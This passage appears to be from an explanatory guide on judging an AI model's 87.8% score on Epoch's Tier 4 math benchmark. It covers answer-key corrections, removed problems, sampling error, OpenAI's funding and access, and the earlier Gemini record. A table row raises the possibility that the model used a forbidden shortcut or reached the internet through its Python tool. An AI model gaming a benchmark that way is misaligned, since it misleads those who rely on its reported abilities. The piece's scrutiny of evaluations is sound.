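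| Answer key | Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 | How many errors remain? |
| Run | The model could use Python and had a limit of 1 million tokens (pieces of text) | Could its Python tool reach the internet? |
| Grading | The model submits a final answer, not a proof | Did any transcript show a guess or a forbidden shortcut? |
| Selection | One score for the model | How many runs and settings did Epoch try? |
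| Report | OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see some of the problems | Did anyone outside Epoch approve the text? |

The score itself is possible, because Epoch normally reports scores on the private problems only, and 36 correct answers out of 41 is 87.8%. With so few problems, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 95%. Two more errors in the answer key could change the score by 5 points.

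Removing the seven problems could also have affected Fable 5's score. With them included, the score would have been 75% if Fable 5 had failed all seven and 90% if it had passed them all. Epoch was right to remove any problem it couldn't repair, but a forecaster could ask whether the seven were harder than the rest.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems is less of a worry here, because its competitor had the top score. For an OpenAI model, a forecaster should ask for a separate score on the problems that OpenAI can't see.

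The forecaster may also want to know how fast models have improved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had earlier set a record of 10% on the original Tier 4, but Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of those 50 problems. Even if correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, Deep Think would have scored about 16% on the other 31, so the errors explain only a small part of the rise from 10% to 88%.

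The score is good evidence that Fable 5 could find the final answers to most of these problems, though the evidence would be stronger if an outsider had read the private transcripts. The score is much weaker evidence about whether the model had reached 90%, because one more correct answer would have raised the score to 90.2%.
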